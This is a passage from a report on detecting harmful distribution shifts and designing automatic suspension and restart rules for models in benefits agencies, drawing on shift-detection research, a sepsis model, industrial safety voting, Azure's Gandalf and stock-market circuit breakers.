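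Nguyen and colleagues also built their own detector. It briefly retrains part of the model to stay right on a set of cases with known answers while contradicting its earlier predictions on the new batch. When the batch is familiar, these aims conflict and the model does worse on the known cases. They conflict less when the batch is unfamiliar, so an unusually good result on the known cases sets off the alarm. The better of the detector's two versions caught at least 99% of batches on six of the seven harmful datasets and stayed mostly silent on four of the harmless ones. On two other harmless datasets, from a bank's marketing calls and from diabetes patients, it gave a false alarm every time. The researchers tuned one setting separately for each dataset, using shifted data that an agency would not have in advance, but a fixed setting did about as well on average.

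Better engineering will not remove all the false alarms. A change in the mix of cases affects accuracy only if it changes the share of cases that the model gets wrong. A detector that examines only the claims also reacts to changes among the cases that the model gets right. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no such detector can track harm perfectly. Their method does not cover concept shift, pure label shift or engineering errors.

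### Testing for harm with known answers

The alternative is to test for the harm itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm, described in the previous section, does this by sounding only when the error rate has risen beyond a stated tolerance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then fed it distorted images in batches of 50, with an error tolerance of ten percentage points. They ran the test 50 times for each distortion. Only moving the digit sideways, which looks trivial to a person, reliably pushed errors past the limit. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them looks more serious but did not consistently cause harm. In a second experiment, with photographs and three levels of fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. Officials who judge by eye whether a change in claims is serious could easily make the same mistake as a person looking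 at the digits.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also simulated a test that looks for any change in a stream of data. It behaved much the same under a slow harmless drift as under a slow harmful one. It failed to detect a harmful shift that lowered accuracy by more than ten points when the shift was present from the first case, because nothing changed after monitoring began. In a public service, if the people who claim on launch day differ from those in the test data, a detector that uses recent weeks as its standard will treat the faulty service as normal.

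Their own method makes no assumption about the type of shift, so it can also detect concept shift. But it needs correct answers for a fair sample of decisions, which closed investigations do not provide.

### Testing for harm without known answers

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replaced the correct answers with predictions. Their method has three steps:

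1. Train a second model to predict, from the details of a case, how large the first model's error will be.
2. Use cases with known answers to choose a cut-off, above which a case counts as high-risk. At most 20% of the cases above it may turn out to have low errors.
3. In live use, track the share of cases above the cut-off, and sound an alarm when it has risen by more than chance and the tolerance allow.

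The second model does not have to predict errors accurately. In the team's tests on four tabular datasets, it explained only 10–26% of the variation in errors, but it usually ranked high-error cases above low-error ones, which is all the method requires.

The most relevant test used American census data. For each state and Puerto Rico, the team trained a model on 2014 records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then tested each model on data from the other 50 places over five years, which gave 250 new datasets per model. The detector caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. It needed about 430 cases on average to raise an alarm. The team counted any rise in error as harmful, however small, so some of the shifts the detector missed may have been minor. A simpler version, which averaged the predicted errors, caught only 1% of the harmful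 shifts.

Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron, an earlier detector that trains a second model to match the original model's predictions on familiar cases and differ from them on new ones. They used health survey data and introduced a shift after at least 1,300 cases.

| Live cases seen | Harmful shifts caught by Detectron | False share of Detectron's alarms | Harmful shifts caught by Amoukou and colleagues' method | False share of its alarms |
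|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96% | 61% | 40% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 60% | 63% | 2% |
| 8,593 | 98% | 60% | 74% | 4% |

Detectron raised a false alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 runs after only 1,000 cases, none of them shifted, so it would be useless as a trip condition. The newer method is far more promising because the invented service's model would process 8,593 cases in less than a week, and no caseworker would have to open a file. However, the method missed a quarter of the harmful shifts.

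Its protection against false alarms depends on the assumption that the share of cases that look high-risk but have low errors does not grow. When the team checked, this assumption held only about half the time, though when it failed, the increase was often less than one percentage point. The increase could be larger in a benefits agency. Suppose the second model has learned that irregular income goes with errors, and a new rule brings in thousands of self-employed people whom the main model handles well. The share of "high-risk" cases would jump, and the agency would suspend a working system. A concept shift would cause the opposite failure. If the savings limit changed, the claims would look the same, so the predicted errors would stay the same while the real ones rose.

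*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that a related method catches harmful shifts and resists false alarms from harmless ones, but again only under assumptions about the shift and the right answers. One practical advantage for agencies is that the method can run without the original training data, which may contain claimants' personal details.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

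Assumptions about predicted errors are hard to check without real answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, therefore use a small number of real answers to correct the predictions. In its basic form, the calculation is

estimated error = predicted error on unchecked cases + (true error − predicted error on checked cases)

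Suppose a second model flags 8% of the invented service's unchecked decisions as wrong. On the 200 audited decisions, it flags 7%, but caseworkers find only 5% to be wrong. The second model overstates the error rate by two percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 8% + (5% − 7%) = 6%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the combined method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In one test, they gradually added noise to the photographs that a model had to classify. The average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method sounded an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labels did so at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no labels, never sounded an alarm during the test. In another test, a small language model began to receive harder questions, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method sounded an alarm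 at about step 500, and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. The alarm came earlier with better predictions, at step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied them and at step 509 when a much smaller model did.

The combined method shortened the delay modestly, by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. The default settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than most agencies would accept. If the invented service's CUSUM improved as much as in the first test, it would detect a doubling of errors about two days sooner. That may be worthwhile for an agency that already has a second model.

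Bad predictions can delay the alarm but do not cause extra false alarms, because the checked cases correct for them. This works only if the checked cases are a random sample of current decisions. If the agency used closed investigations, for instance, it would learn how the second model misjudged flagged claims and wrongly apply that correction to unflagged ones.

### What an agency needs from a detector

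A detector that performs well in an experiment may still be unusable in an office. Cobb and Van Looveren name three needs that researchers tend to neglect.

Users need to know how often the detector will sound an alarm when nothing has changed. The 5% false alarm rate in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues is per batch, so testing one batch a night would give about 18 false alarms a year.

The user also shouldn't have to guess in advance what will change. One way to avoid this is to train a program to tell recent claims from older ones. If it can tell them apart on claims it has not seen before, something has changed. In 2022, Cobb and Van Looveren knew of no version of this approach for continuous monitoring.

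Finally, the detector must ignore changes that the user expects. Their example is a model that examines skin lesions in a clinic where patients of different ages come at different times of day. The model works for all ages, but a simple detector would sound an alarm every morning. A benefits agency likewise expects student claims in summer, heating claims in winter and new payment rates in April. It should compare this August's claims with last August's, or group claims by type before comparing them. It needs to do this even when it knows the right answers, because the error rate may also follow the seasons.

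An alarm is more useful if it comes with a likely cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate changes in the population from faults in the data supply. If the income field is suddenly blank in a third of claims, more people may have no income, or a connection to the tax office may have broken. Their method reproduces both kinds of change on older cases with known answers and measures how the model performs. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help. This matters to an agency because it can repair a data feed but can't reverse a change caused by a recession. The data supply can also change without breaking. In the British child benefit checks of 2025, discussed later, the window of travel data widened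 without anyone noticing.

### The sepsis model that Michigan switched off

The COVID-19 pandemic brought a large shift for the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model's first version used a fixed formula, so it could not adapt to new patients. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many.

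Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's.

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Second | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Third | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Fourth | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
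| Sixth | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the share had stayed at 9–10%. A trip condition set at 12% would have suspended the alerts in the third week, perhaps a week before Michigan acted, if Michigan's own figures followed the average. The number of alerts was a weaker signal. In the third week it was only 6% above its earlier peak, because hospitals were emptying and this hid much of the change. For the same reason, a benefits agency should track the share of claims that its model flags as well as the number. The share is available immediately and needs no special software.

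It remains unclear whether suspension was the right decision, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The alerts were still a burden, and hospitals had designed their response to them for bacterial sepsis, so that response may not suit patients with COVID-19. Michigan could pause the alerts without leaving patients unattended, because the model only advised staff who were already caring for them. A benefits agency that relied on a model to approve payments would have had a much harder choice.

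In November 2022, the vendor released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The chance that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without sepsis ranged from 82% to 92%, with large differences between institutions. It still produced many false alerts. Each site therefore needs to set its thresholds from its own records.

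### When the model itself changes

The system can also change while the claimants stay the same. This is a particular risk for an assistant built on a hosted language model, which runs on a supplier's computers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that suppliers alter such models for safety, cost or technical reasons, often without notice. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model in use may then differ from the one described in compliance documents. Even a complete set of test results could be for a model the agency no longer uses.

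*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) indicates how common such changes are. The researchers sent hourly requests to 189 hosted models from ten suppliers for more than four months and compared the probabilities each model gave to its possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the models. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and which users might expect to stay fixed. One supplier replied that it makes changes regularly but would not give details. At this rate, an agency using one hosted model can expect an unannounced change about once every two years.

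Watching one model this way cost about 14 cents a year, but the method needs the probabilities, which many suppliers do not provide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* avoids the need for them by using prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, so that even a tiny change in the model alters how often each answer appears. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every model.

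*You've Changed* (2025), which detects updates from the text a model produces, acknowledges that knowing only that a model has changed has limited value in many uses. None of these checks can show whether the new version is worse. To find out, the agency can run its stored test questions overnight as soon as it detects a change and compare the results with the old version's. The supplier controls the old version, so the agency may not be able to return to it. A contract should therefore require notice of changes and access to the previous version for some months.

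### What a shift alarm should set off

In most cases, a shift alarm should trigger an audit without suspending the system. Detectors that examine only the claims raise too many false alarms over harmless changes, and detectors that avoid this problem miss many harmful shifts. Neither type can detect a change in the law that leaves the claims looking the same. Regular audits should therefore not be reduced just because a detector has raised no alarm.

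The alarm is useful mainly because it shows auditors where to look. Suppose 10% of the invented service's claims now come from an unfamiliar group, and the model gets 20% of them wrong instead of 5%. The overall error rate rises only to 6.5%, which is below the CUSUM's allowance of 7.2%, so the regular audit might never trip. But two caseworkers who spent a week checking 100 claims from the new group would find about 20 errors instead of the usual five. Meanwhile, the agency could suspend the model for that group alone, which would do little harm in the invented service because benefits continue unless an investigator acts.

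After an alarm, an agency could also lower the threshold for the error-rate trip, but extra auditing works better. With a threshold of 7 and 200 checks a week, the CUSUM takes 1.7 weeks on average to detect a doubling of errors. Lowering the threshold to 5 for the eight weeks after an alarm would shorten this to 1.2 weeks, with about a 17% chance of a false trip during that time. Keeping the threshold at 7 and checking 400 cases a week would shorten it to six days, with about a 5% chance of a false trip. The extra checks require four more caseworkers for eight weeks, so a lower threshold makes sense mainly for an agency that cannot spare them.

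Two kinds of change justify automatic suspension on their own. One is an obvious failure in the data supply, such as an income field that is blank in every claim, because no model can be trusted with such data and the fault is usually quick to confirm. The other is an unannounced change to a hosted model that helps make adverse decisions. About once every two years, those decisions would be held overnight while the test questions run, delaying them by a day.

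## Combining signals and restarting: evidence from industrial safety and software releases

A distribution shift alarm is usually too unreliable to suspend a system by itself, but an agency could require a second signal to confirm it. Chemical plants also combine signals. When a pressure or temperature passes its limit, an automatic safety system closes valves and shuts the process down. One faulty sensor could shut down a safe plant or leave a dangerous one running, so engineers often install several and have the system act only when a set number of them show that the limit has been passed.

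### How voting works

Any one sensor can shut the plant down in a one-out-of-three arrangement, while a two-out-of-three arrangement requires signals from at least two. According to Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), the choice depends on the level of safety the plant needs, how often false trips would occur and what they would cost.

Suppose a benefits agency has three independent signals. Each has a 5% chance of firing falsely in any week and an 80% chance of catching a real fault.

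| Rule | Chance of a false trip in a week | False trips a year | Chance of catching a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 5% | 2.6 | 80% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 7.4 | 99% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.4 | 90% |
| All three | 0.01% | Less than 0.01 | 51% |

If any one of the three signals is enough to trip the system, the chance of a false trip is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. If two of the three must fire, the chance is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. The two-out-of-three rule does better than a single signal on both measures.

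The international standard for these safety systems, IEC 61511, requires designers to state the highest false-trip rate they will accept. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) finds that safety engineers often neglect this requirement because they concentrate on missed trips. But false trips also make a plant less safe, because operators stop trusting a safety function that trips too often and may bypass it, and every restart is another opportunity for human error. An agency should set its own maximum before it chooses a rule. A limit of one false trip in two years, for example, would leave only the bottom two rows of the table.

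### When signals share a cause

The figures in the table depend on the signals going wrong independently. In a plant, one technician may miscalibrate all three sensors, or the same cold night may freeze them. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The usual model has a single parameter, β (beta), which is the share of failures that have a common cause. It treats the rest as independent. Applying it to the agency's signals, for both false firings and misses, gives these results:

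| Share with a common cause (β) | Any one of three: false trips per week | Any one of three: faults caught | Two of three: false trips per week | Two of three: faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 99% | 0.7% | 90% |
| 15% | 13% | 96% | 1.3% | 89% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 2.7% | 87% |
| 100% | 5% | 80% | 5% | 80% |

At 15%, false trips under the two-out-of-three rule nearly double. At 100%, three signals are no better than one.

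In plants, common causes account for almost all the false trips that remain after voting. Ye's formula for two out of three is

false-trip rate = 6(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

where λ is the rate at which one sensor fails in a way that calls for a shutdown, and T is the average repair time. The first term covers a second sensor failing independently before anyone has repaired the first. Suppose λ is five failures per million hours, T is 24 hours and β is 15%. The first term is then about 0.003 per million hours and the second is 0.75, so requiring a third sensor to agree would hardly help.

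Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated β from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. They found 112 dangerous process-sensor failures that automatic checks had not detected, 32 of them in common-cause events. The share varied greatly between installations. They suggested a general figure of 15%, compared with 6% in an industry handbook, and concluded that earlier reliability calculations may have been too optimistic. Their data cover missed trips, so β for false trips may differ.

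Twice in one week in February 1983, both breakers that should have automatically shut down the Salem 1 nuclear reactor in New Jersey failed to open, and staff had to shut it down by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to wear caused by improper maintenance of the relays that open the breakers. The second breaker gave no protection against this common-cause failure because it had received the same poor maintenance.

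In a benefits agency, the common cause may be a mistaken assumption. If another department supplies wrong but normal-looking income figures, for example, neither the auditors nor the shift detector will notice, so only complaints can reveal the fault. The any-one rule would still catch it 82% of the time, but the two-out-of-three rule would catch it only 8% of the time, because a second signal would have to fire by accident. In several of the benefit systems discussed later, quality checks relied on the same assumption as the system.

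### Why an agency's signals are harder to combine

An agency's signals respond at different times, unlike three pressure sensors on one pipe, which measure the same thing at the same moment. A shift detector may fire on the first night, an audit after two weeks, and complaints in between. If the rule counts only signals that fire in the same week, it may never trip. The agency could keep each signal's vote open for eight weeks, but then false votes would also have longer to coincide, and the chance of a false trip in an eight-week period would rise from 6% to 26%.

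The agency must also decide how to count a missing vote. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that shut down after one of its three controllers failed, even though the system used two-out-of-three voting. Such a system can tolerate one failure only while the controllers stay synchronised and can communicate; otherwise, it shuts down deliberately. If an agency's auditors are away for a week and their missing result counts as a vote to suspend, either remaining signal can trip the system, and the chance of a false trip that week is almost 10%. If the missing result counts as a vote to continue, both remaining signals must fire, and the chance of catching a real fault drops to 64%.

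Voting is most useful for noisy signals, and a good audit does not need it. With a threshold of 7, the invented service's CUSUM trips falsely about once in six years, compared with about once in two and a half years for the two-out-of-three rule in the example. Requiring a second signal to confirm the audit would therefore delay the suspension of a faulty model and prevent very few false trips.

### Staying off until somebody decides

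A plant shutdown normally lasts until a person ends it. IEC 61511 requires the process to stay in its safe state until a reset, unless otherwise stated in the written safety requirements. Engineers call such a shutdown latched. Ed Marszal, head of the safety consultancy Kenexis, explains why with the example of a furnace that shuts off its fuel gas because the pressure is too high. Once the valves close, the pressure downstream of them falls. If the sensor is on that side, its reading will no longer be high, and without a latch the valves could reopen while the original fault remained.

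The same thing would happen in the invented service. When the model stops issuing flags, complaints about new flags stop too. A rule that restarted the model when complaints fell would restart it after every suspension, whether or not anyone had found the cause.

Permission to restart should also be separate from the restart. A machinery-safety standard quoted in *5.2.2 Manual reset function* requires the reset to be a deliberate action that does not set the machine in motion. In an agency, the official's signature should not automatically release all the flags the model would have issued during the suspension.

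Manual resets can cause trouble as well. Marszal recalls an ice storm in Ohio that froze every manual reset, and accepts that an automatic reset is sometimes less hazardous. A benefits agency could face a similar problem if the only official authorized to restart a payment system were on leave. The agency should name a deputy and set a deadline for deciding whether to restart.

Software engineers often let a system restart itself. Their version of the circuit breaker stops one program from sending requests to another that is failing. As in an electrical circuit, requests flow when the breaker is "closed" and stop when it is "open". Many breakers also have a "half-open" state, in which they let a few requests through to test whether the other program has recovered. If the requests succeed, normal traffic resumes.

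The messaging company Slack built breakers for the internal system that tests its engineers' code. Slack's *Slowing Down to Speed Up* explains that these breakers skip the half-open state. They monitor the error rates of the services that the tests depend on, and postponed tests resume when those rates fall. Slack can allow an automatic restart because postponing a test does little harm and monitoring continues while the breaker is open. Slack reports two years without the chain-reaction failures that had been common before, but it was also changing other parts of its testing process. At first, the breakers only sent alerts, so engineers could see when they would have tripped before letting them postpone tests. An agency could introduce a trip condition in the same way and count the false trips during the trial.

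Under the invented service's reset rule, the agency tests a suspended model on scores that nobody acts on, so caseworkers can check its answers only against the case file. A limited restart, like that of the British child benefit checks discussed later, would add evidence from investigations. At 50 flags a week, the agency would need more than three weeks to issue the 170 flags its CUSUM needs to detect a rise in wrongful flags, and another eight weeks for the investigations. A person should approve each increase in the weekly number of flags.

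### How Gandalf stops faulty software releases

Microsoft's Gandalf monitors updates to Azure, the company's cloud computing service, and automatically stops any that appear to cause faults. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes more than 18 months of operation on live systems. Azure began over 300 updates a day, often several on the same group of machines, so the main difficulty was working out which update, if any, had caused a fault.

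Gandalf does this in five steps:

1. It groups similar error messages and forecasts how often each kind of fault should occur, using the past 30 days. A count more than four standard deviations from the forecast is an anomaly.
2. Each fault counts as a vote against every component that Azure had recently updated on that machine. If the update came after the fault, the fault counts as a veto, because the update can't have caused it.
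3. The program checks where the faults occurred. If fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault received a given update during the period, it drops that update from suspicion.
4. It blames the remaining update with the highest score, and gradually reduces the scores of older updates.
5. A classifier trained on earlier cases considers how many machines and customers the fault affects. If the effect is serious enough, Gandalf stops the update and sends the evidence to the team responsible.

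The score combines votes and vetoes as follows:

score = Σ wᵢ log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

Here Pᵢ is the number of votes within one hour, 24 hours or 72 hours of the update, or over the whole period since. The weights wᵢ for these periods are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the earliest faults count most. B is the number of vetoes over 72 hours. Suppose 50 machines develop a fault within an hour of an update. With no earlier faults, the score is about 59, using natural logarithms. If 40 machines had the same fault in the three days before the update, the score is about −20. A rule that counted only faults after the update would treat both cases alike.

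A fast layer analyzes data from the hour before and after each update and produces a decision in about five minutes. A slower layer analyzes 30 days of data in about three hours. The slower layer is needed because some faults take days to appear; one network update caused crashes 24 to 72 hours after installation.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Li and colleagues report precision, the share of stops that were justified, and recall, which is normally the share of faulty updates that the program caught. The figures come from live updates during an eight-month period between January and November 2018.

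| Type of update | Precision | Reported recall | Basis for the recall figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the machines that run customers' programs | 92.4% | 100% | No faulty update caused a high-impact outage |
| Services that manage those machines | 94.9% | 99.8% | Two missed problems in more than 1,200 regional deployments |

When Gandalf stopped releases of software on customers' machines, about one stop in 13 was a mistake. It caught 155 critical failures early, but its 100% detection rate does not rule out missed faults with smaller effects.

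For the management services, Gandalf flagged 39 problems, two of which were false alarms, and missed two others. It caught 37 of 39 real problems, a recall of 94.9% by the usual definition. The reported 99.8% is about what one gets by counting the two misses against all 1,200 deployments, most of which had no problems. The lower figure is still good, but it is based on only 39 real problems.

One of the misses happened because the logs were incomplete. In the other, the faulty component produced only general timeout messages. Gandalf also sometimes identified the wrong update as the cause of a fault. In one case, an update deleted a folder without causing any immediate fault, and Gandalf later flagged a different update that tried to use the folder.

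People could overrule the Gandalf program. In one case, it stopped an update, but the team responsible was sure from experience that the update had not caused the faults, and the release manager let it continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage, and the team then found that the update had caused the faults. This supports giving someone outside the team that runs a benefits model the authority to reset it after a suspension.

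### Why benefit decisions are harder to judge

A crashed computer records the failure within seconds, and nobody disputes that it crashed. But an agency learns of a wrong benefit decision only if a caseworker, an investigator or the claimant notices it, and they may disagree about whether it was wrong. Gandalf also has far more data, logging about 600 million requests a day, while the invented service audits 200 decisions a week and normally finds about ten errors.

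Gandalf's task is also narrower, because it looks only for faults that updates cause. A system that handles claims could develop faults without an update, if a recession changed who claims or Parliament changed the law. When Gandalf stops an update by mistake, the old version usually keeps running, so the mistake mainly causes a delay and takes up some engineers' time.

Tracing a fault to a particular update is easier for an agency, which may update its model only a few times a year and so will seldom have several recent updates to choose between. A similar monitor would suit technical faults in a benefits system, such as blank fields, failed payments and letters that do not print, because these leave clear records. The agency would still need an audit to judge whether a decision was right.

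### Limiting the harm before a trip

Azure releases each update in phases. The update passes through three trial environments, called stage, canary and pilot, then goes to a lightly used region, a busier one, and finally the remaining regions in two halves. Microsoft builds waiting time into each phase so that faults can appear while few customers are exposed. Gandalf blocked 99.2% of suspicious updates before they reached full production. This was partly due to the staged release, without which the same faults would have reached many more customers before Gandalf could respond.

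An agency can use this method even if its trip condition is slow. Suppose a new version of the invented service's model doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%. If the new version handles all claims, the CUSUM takes 1.7 weeks on average to trip, and the new version makes about 850 extra wrong decisions in that time. If it handles only 5% of claims, chosen at random, and the agency moves its 200 weekly checks to those claims, the delay is the same but there are only about 43 extra errors. With 1% of claims, the agency has only 100 decisions a week to check, so detection takes twice as long, but the extra errors fall to about 17.

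The old version still handles the remaining claims, which also serve as a comparison group. If errors rise in both groups, the new version is probably not the cause. The comparison works only if the agency assigns claims at random. If it tried the new version in just one local office, a difference in errors could be due to that office rather than the new version.

Some faults appear only in the later stages. One Azure update passed all its trials and then failed in a single region in France, where it was incompatible with another component. Gandalf stopped it after it had affected three customer subscriptions. Similarly, a 5% sample of benefit claims may contain too few people with foreign pensions to reveal a fault that affects only them. The audits should therefore continue at every stage.

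Each stage must also last long enough for evidence to arrive. If an agency waited eight weeks for investigations at each of Azure's seven stages, a release would take more than a year. With weekly audits, it could use three stages of a few weeks each. But staged release does not protect against faults that begin when the claimants or the law change.

### How quickly a stop takes effect

Stopping a model can take very little time once someone decides to do it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system covers OpenAI's research computers, which run far larger workloads than a benefits agency would. The invented service's model makes about one decision a minute, so a stop that quick would usually come before the next decision. But the model makes about 17,000 decisions during the 1.7 weeks its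 CUSUM needs to detect a doubling of errors. A benefits agency should therefore spend money on faster audits before trying to shorten the shutdown.

The monitoring can also fail, and the agency has to decide in advance what happens then. OpenAI built its monitoring system to stop model output if the system itself goes down. Slack chose the opposite for its code tests and lets requests through when monitoring data are unavailable. OpenAI's choice is safer for a model that leads to debts or penalties. If a manager moves the auditors to other work and no results arrive for two weeks, the model should stop issuing flags. Otherwise, anyone could disable the trip condition by cancelling the audits. A system that approves payments, however, should keep paying while the agency restores the checks.

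## Stock-market trading halts: evidence on automatic stops

Stock exchanges have used automatic stops since 1988. Unlike valves and software updates, traders can react to a threshold, and because they know the thresholds in advance, they can act before a stop happens. The exchanges have changed their thresholds several times, usually after a halt that seemed unnecessary or a crash that no halt interrupted.

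### How a market-wide halt works

In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day and cannot begin after 3:25 p.m.

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a committee of exchanges, describes how trading stops and restarts. A computer checks the index every second. When the index crosses a threshold, the exchanges send halt messages for more than 9,000 shares and funds, and the options markets stop too. After 15 minutes, each stock's main exchange holds an auction to collect buy and sell orders and find a price at which trading can restart.

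The halts date from the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in a day. The *Working Group Staff Report on Circuit Breakers*, written by US regulators' staff, explains that they were meant to replace "ad hoc and destabilizing" stoppages, which occur when buyers run out, with orderly ones planned in advance. The same argument applies to a benefits agency. A badly faulty system will probably stop sooner or later, perhaps by court order, and the agency will cope better if it has already decided what happens to the work.

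### How the thresholds moved

The first thresholds were fixed numbers of points on the Dow. The history below comes from the Working Group and from *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the Securities and Exchange Commission order that made the present rules permanent.

| Year of approval | Thresholds | Length of the halts |
|---|---|---|
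| 1988 | 250 and 400 points (12% and 19% at first, but only 4.5% and 7% by July 1996) | One hour and two hours, halved or better in 1996 |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points (4.5% and 7.2% by October 1997) | 30 minutes and one hour |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | Up to one hour, up to two hours, and the rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, and the rest of the day |

The early thresholds were fixed in points, so they tightened unintentionally as share prices rose and 250 points became a smaller percentage of the index. A benefits agency would have the same problem if it suspended its model at 300 complaints a week and its caseload then doubled.

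The first halt came at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, with the Dow down 4.5%. It had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and SEC staff found little evidence that buyers had run out. Trading resumed at 3:06. Within 24 minutes the index had fallen another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that neither fall had justified a halt, so both were false trips. Some people thought the second threshold had encouraged selling after the first halt, because it was so close and reaching it would end trading for the day.

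The exchanges responded with much wider limits, which proved too wide twelve years later. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% by 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Some stocks traded for as little as one cent. The fall did not reach the 10% threshold, and IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), a review by one of the exchanges, reports a consensus that a halt would have been better. A lower threshold alone would not have produced one, because the 1998 rules allowed no halt for a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m., and the crash began at 2:32. The 2012 reform therefore lowered the thresholds and extended the hours in which a halt could occur. An agency would leave a similar gap if it stopped its audits every April, when new payment rates arrive and staff are busy.

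The Working Group compares this history to a pendulum, with each change correcting the most recent mistake. An agency can avoid some of these reversals if it states before launch how many false trips and how much delay it will accept. For example, if it chose a threshold that allows one false trip in six years, a single false trip is no reason to raise the threshold.

Exchanges must now report to the SEC within six months of any halt and review the halt rules after any fall of more than 5%, even if trading continued. The invented service could likewise review its rules whenever its CUSUM total passes 5, even if it doesn't reach the threshold of 7.

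### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the claim that prices fall faster as they near the threshold for a trading halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) explains the mechanism in a market that otherwise works perfectly. That market has two groups of investors, one more optimistic about future dividends than the other, and the optimists borrow money to buy extra shares.

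1. In normal trading, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth.
2. During a halt, the optimists cannot sell if the news gets worse, and they might be unable to repay their loans. They therefore refuse to hold shares bought with borrowed money when trading stops.
3. The pessimists have to be willing to buy those shares, so the price at the moment of the halt falls to the pessimists' valuation.
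4. The optimists expect this and begin selling before the price reaches the threshold, which pushes it closer.

Suppose optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists value it at $90. If the optimists own 80% of the wealth, the price falls from $98 in normal trading to $90 at a halt, compared with a fall from $95 to $90 if they own half. The price therefore falls further when pessimists hold less of the wealth.

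In the model, a halt makes very large daily price swings rarer and medium-sized ones more common. According to a 2023 version of the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), halts can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading serves to share risk and how much is irrational speculation.

The model also implies that records from before a breaker existed will understate how often the breaker will trip, because traders were not yet reacting to it. A designer who relies on those records may set the threshold too tight.

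*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, by Vereckey, describes a test of the model on trades in S&P 500 futures, contracts on the future level of the index, from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. These results fit the model, but prices also tend to swing more in any severe fall, so the pattern does not by itself show how much the threshold contributed.

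### China's four trading days

China introduced market-wide halts on 1 January 2016, after its main share index lost 45% in three months the previous summer. A 5% move in the index in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. and trading halted. After the halt, the index took less than seven minutes to extend its fall to 7%. On 7 January the market opened at 9:30 a.m., halted at 9:42 and closed for the day at 9:58. The regulators suspended the rule from the next day. The stock market lost more than 10% of its value in the four trading days the rule was in force.

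The second threshold, which closed the market, was only two percentage points beyond the first, so anyone who needed to sell that day had a strong reason to hurry when trading resumed after the first halt. The American rules of 1997 had the same weakness. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, also thinks the Chinese thresholds were too tight for a market where prices normally move more than in the United States.

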